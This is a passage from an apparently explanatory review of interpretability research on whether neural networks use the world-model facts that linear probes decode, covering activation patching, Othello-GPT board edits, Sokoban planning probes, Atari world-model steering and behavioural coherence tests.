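If the network does as well as before, it didn't need the linearly decodable form of the fact at that layer for that task. It may have used the fact in an earlier layer, or may still hold it in a form that only a non-linear computation can recover.

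### Replacing activations with those of another run

A third kind of test copies activations from one run of an agent into another run of the same agent. The researcher prepares two games that are identical except that the knife is in the kitchen in the donor game and in the pantry in the recipient game. At a chosen step and layer, the researcher replaces the recipient's activations with the donor's and lets the run continue. If the agent then looks for the knife in the kitchen, the copied activations carry information that determines where the agent looks.

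This edit uses values that the network itself produced, so it is less likely than a large steering vector to push the agent into an unnatural state. But a full copy also transfers every other difference between the runs. To test the probe's direction alone, the researcher can transfer just the donor's score:

z′ = z_recipient + ((w·z_donor − w·z_recipient) / ‖w‖²) w

With the two-number probe, a recipient at (0, 2) has a score of −1 and a donor at (3, 2) has a score of 2. The edited state is (2.4, 0.8), which has the donor's score but keeps the recipient's value in the perpendicular direction.

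The best control is a second donor from a different game where the knife is in the pantry, as in the recipient game. Copying its activations should leave the search unchanged. If the player heads for the kitchen anyway, the copying itself probably caused the change. A random direction of equal size is a useful control for the version that transfers only the score.

A null result may again mean that the agent used a second copy of the fact. This is a particular problem with language-model agents because the prompt usually stays available at every step, so later layers and tokens can recover the original fact from it. Such copies may help explain why the edits by Okcu and colleagues gave only limited control over moves in the grid world, and why the patches by Sun and Kazakov never changed the agent's next tool call. Editing all tokens that mention the fact, or testing facts that the agent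 had to infer, would make a null result more informative.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The clearest positive results come from Othello-GPT, whose board state is decodable with a linear probe under the right labels. Li and colleagues gave the model a partial game, chose one square, and changed the activations until their MLP probe reported a different disc there. They did this by gradient descent, with the probe fixed and the activations x as the adjustable quantity:

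x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe reports, B′ is the altered board, and L is the cross-entropy loss between them.

Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the model restored the original disc in the next layer. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at the last move in every layer from a chosen one onwards, and the model stopped restoring the disc.

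They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move on the list and each legal move missing from it as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each missing legal move means there is an illegal one on the list, so a case with any errors has at least two, and at most 6% of cases had any. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have memorised the right moves for them from its training games. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without an edit.

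Nanda and colleagues got similar results by steering with their linear probe. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer gave an average of 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02. These results are compared with making no edit, rather than a random edit. A random control matters less here because merely disrupting the network would hardly ever produce exactly the legal moves for the altered board.

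The effect doesn't require a large model. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that interventions on a model with four layers and one attention head per layer work about as well as on the original, which has eight layers and eight heads per layer.

Othello-GPT may also use something other than its board representation to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common as the game went on. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model could use a simpler rule. Yet edits to the board representation in 1,000 late positions still gave an average of only 0.112 errors, so the model evidently depends on the board even where it may also have a shortcut.

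### Planned moves in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same approach to an agent that acts. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The agent is model-free, so its design includes no separate model for predicting what actions will do. It has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

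The probes predicted the agent's future moves using two labels for each square. One label gives the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label can be one of four directions or "never". The researchers could assign the labels only after the episode had ended. A probe for one square has just 160 weights (32 × 5). The researchers trained it on 3,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others.

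Most squares are labeled "never", so Bush and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Probes on the agent's state scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. Giving the probes the surrounding three-by-three patch barely improved scores for the agent's state but considerably improved the observation baseline.

The baseline is weaker than it looks, though, because it uses at most nine squares, whereas the agent's layers have already combined information from across the board. A probe on an untrained copy of the agent would show how much of the agent probe's advantage over the baseline comes from combining information this way, without any training.

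Their interventions provide much stronger evidence. The team built levels that the agent would normally solve by a short route but could also solve by a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to one square to start the player or the box on the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The edit specified only the beginning of that route, so the agent had to work out most of it itself.

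The control vectors came from randomly initialised probes and were scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates in percent for five sets of vectors on 200 levels of each type, with standard deviations for the random ones.

| Layer edited | Player's route: probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
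| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their success rates also varied widely. For the player's route in layer 3, the mean was 27.8% and the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one random set must have succeeded in more than 60% of the levels. Testing only that set would have made the probe's direction seem much less important than it is.

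For the box's route, the probe's lead is only 25 points in layer 1, compared with 77 points in layer 3, so the evidence that the agent uses this information is weaker in layer 1.

Two further results fit the claim that the agent plans. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' macro-F1 rose over the 15 extra updates, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around when its plans became decodable. The second result is only a correlation, since many abilities improve together during training.

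### Steering a learned simulator

Zhang probed two Atari world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. Both predict what the game will show next but don't choose actions, so a test of whether they use what the probe finds has to examine their predictions. IRIS divides each image into 16 tokens and predicts tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise.

The probe results suggest that decoding alone reveals little about what IRIS's transformer does. Linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout reached an R² of 0.83 in the image encoder, before the transformer, and at most 0.85 in the transformer's layers. The transformer could therefore have passed the position along without using it.

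Zhang pushed the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along the probe's direction and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted tokens changed. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was 0.97 for each of the ball's horizontal position, the ball's vertical position and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model functionally uses these representations.

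The correlation doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because pushing along almost any direction would produce a correlation. For small pushes, this divergence normally grows with the square of the push. With pushes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, that growth alone gives a correlation of 0.96. Zhang doesn't report results for a random direction for comparison.

The sizes of the changes are more informative than the correlation, but they raise doubts about whether the agent uses what the probe finds about the ball. A push of 40 changed the predictions by 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. Replacing the single token that covers the score and some bricks changed them by more than 1.0. Without a push in a random direction for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the 0.002 change is more than noise.

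The measure also doesn't capture what changed in the prediction. If the model uses the ball's position, a push towards "further right" should make the predicted ball appear further right. A researcher could test this by turning the predicted tokens back into an image and measuring where the ball is. Zhang reports interventions only for IRIS on Breakout, so the evidence for DIAMOND and for Pong is limited to decoding.

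### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

A planner can fail even when a linear probe recovers all the information needed for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, the block-pushing task. The planner generates many action sequences, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and ranks the sequences by how close those encodings are to the encoding of a goal image.

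They trained the versions for one pass through the data with different additional objectives. One was to predict the action that led from one encoding to the next. Another was to predict the action a demonstrator took, given the current and goal encodings. "Ranking" in the table is the rank correlation between a plan's distance from the goal in the latent space and its real distance in the simulator.

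| Version | State R² | Ranking | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With action prediction | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With four additional objectives | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| With action and goal-action prediction | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| Without the term that keeps encodings spread out | −6.14 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

The probe detected the version whose encodings had collapsed but couldn't distinguish the other four, whose success rates differed by up to 43 points.

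The planner can choose the worse plan even when a linear probe recovers the block's distance from the goal perfectly, because the planner gives every number in the encoding equal weight. Suppose the encoding has two numbers, 0.1 times the block's distance from the goal in centimetres and an irrelevant detail of the image, and the goal's encoding is (0, 0). Plan A leaves the block 1 cm away with an irrelevant value of 2, so its encoding is (0.1, 2). Plan B leaves the block 10 cm away with an irrelevant value of 0.5, so its encoding is (1, 0.5). The encodings are 2.00 and 1.12 from the goal's, so the planner chooses plan B, which leaves the block farther away. A linear probe can recover the block's distance by multiplying the first number by 10 and ignoring the second.

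Better ranking explains only part of the result. The version with action prediction alone ranked random plans slightly better than the best version did, yet its success rate was 29 points lower. Every version's rankings were close to random among the plans left after the planner had narrowed its search.

The 43-point gap was also measured early in training. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each version once, so their error bars don't include variation between training runs. The comparison still shows that models with similar probe scores can behave very differently, but it doesn't establish how large the difference usually is.

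### Can behaviour reveal an incoherent world model?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) starts from the model's behaviour, whereas the probes and interventions above start from a fact that the researcher has chosen. If two histories lead to the same state, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is valid from only one of them, the model should accept it only after the history that leads to that state.

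One test used transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and measured whether they treated equivalent histories alike. A model trained on random walks scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it included longer continuations. A model can therefore make legal moves one at a time even though its predictions don't fit together into a single map.

Vafa and colleagues ran a detour test on two versions of Othello-GPT, in which they replaced the model's chosen move with another legal one and let it continue. The version that Nanda and colleagues had edited, which was trained on random games, played almost perfectly despite the detours, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately.

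This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on decoding alone. Li and colleagues' MLP probe had an error rate of 9.4% per square on the championship model, compared with 25.4% on a network with random weights, so by the usual standard the model represented the board.

Part of the problem, however, is how researchers read the probe's score. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the championship model's 9.4% error rate would give a fully correct board in only 0.2% of positions (0.906⁶⁴), compared with 33% for the model trained on random games, which has a 1.7% error rate. Errors probably cluster, so the true shares would be higher, but measuring exact match would have shown that the championship model's board was unreliable. The detour test also favours the model trained on random games, since a random legal move looks like its training data but may be very unusual for a model trained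 on expert play.

Interventions answer the objection better than decoding does. The model whose board can be edited successfully is also the one that passes the behavioural tests, so the two kinds of evidence agree where both exist. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the Othello-GPT interventions as tentative evidence of a world model, limited to toy domains. It defines a world model partly by whether the language model's output is consistent with how the world works, so a high probe score alone wouldn't meet its definition.

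The failures in Manhattan may also depend on the network's depth. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi benchmark with 48 layers instead of the 12 in the smaller original model. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them made almost no difference. A transformer has to update the taxi's position over many turns within a fixed number of layers, so a shallow one may have too few to compute a coherent map.

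Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, extended the objection to physics. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, which it learned to predict accurately, then fine-tuned it on a few examples to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should generalise easily from these examples, but the forces this one predicted followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and investigates the unexplained cause.

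This result is compatible with claims about decoded positions. A network can predict an orbit by fitting its shape, as Kepler did, without computing a force. It might then represent the planet's position but not the force on it, in which case only a claim about forces would be wrong. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so a failure may partly reflect how it adapts to a small dataset. Vafa and colleagues' test still comes closer to testing for what people usually mean by a world model, because it measures whether the network can apply what it has learned to a new question.

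A researcher can combine the behavioural test with the probe for a text-game agent by preparing two histories that end in the same state with the same knowledge. For example, the player could fetch the carrot before the knife in one history and after it in the other, ending both in the kitchen with the same objects. If the probe decodes the same facts from both latent states but the agent's choices differ over the next several steps, the agent is acting on something besides the decoded facts. If the decoded facts also differ, transferring the probe's scores from one run to the other tests whether that difference causes the different choices.
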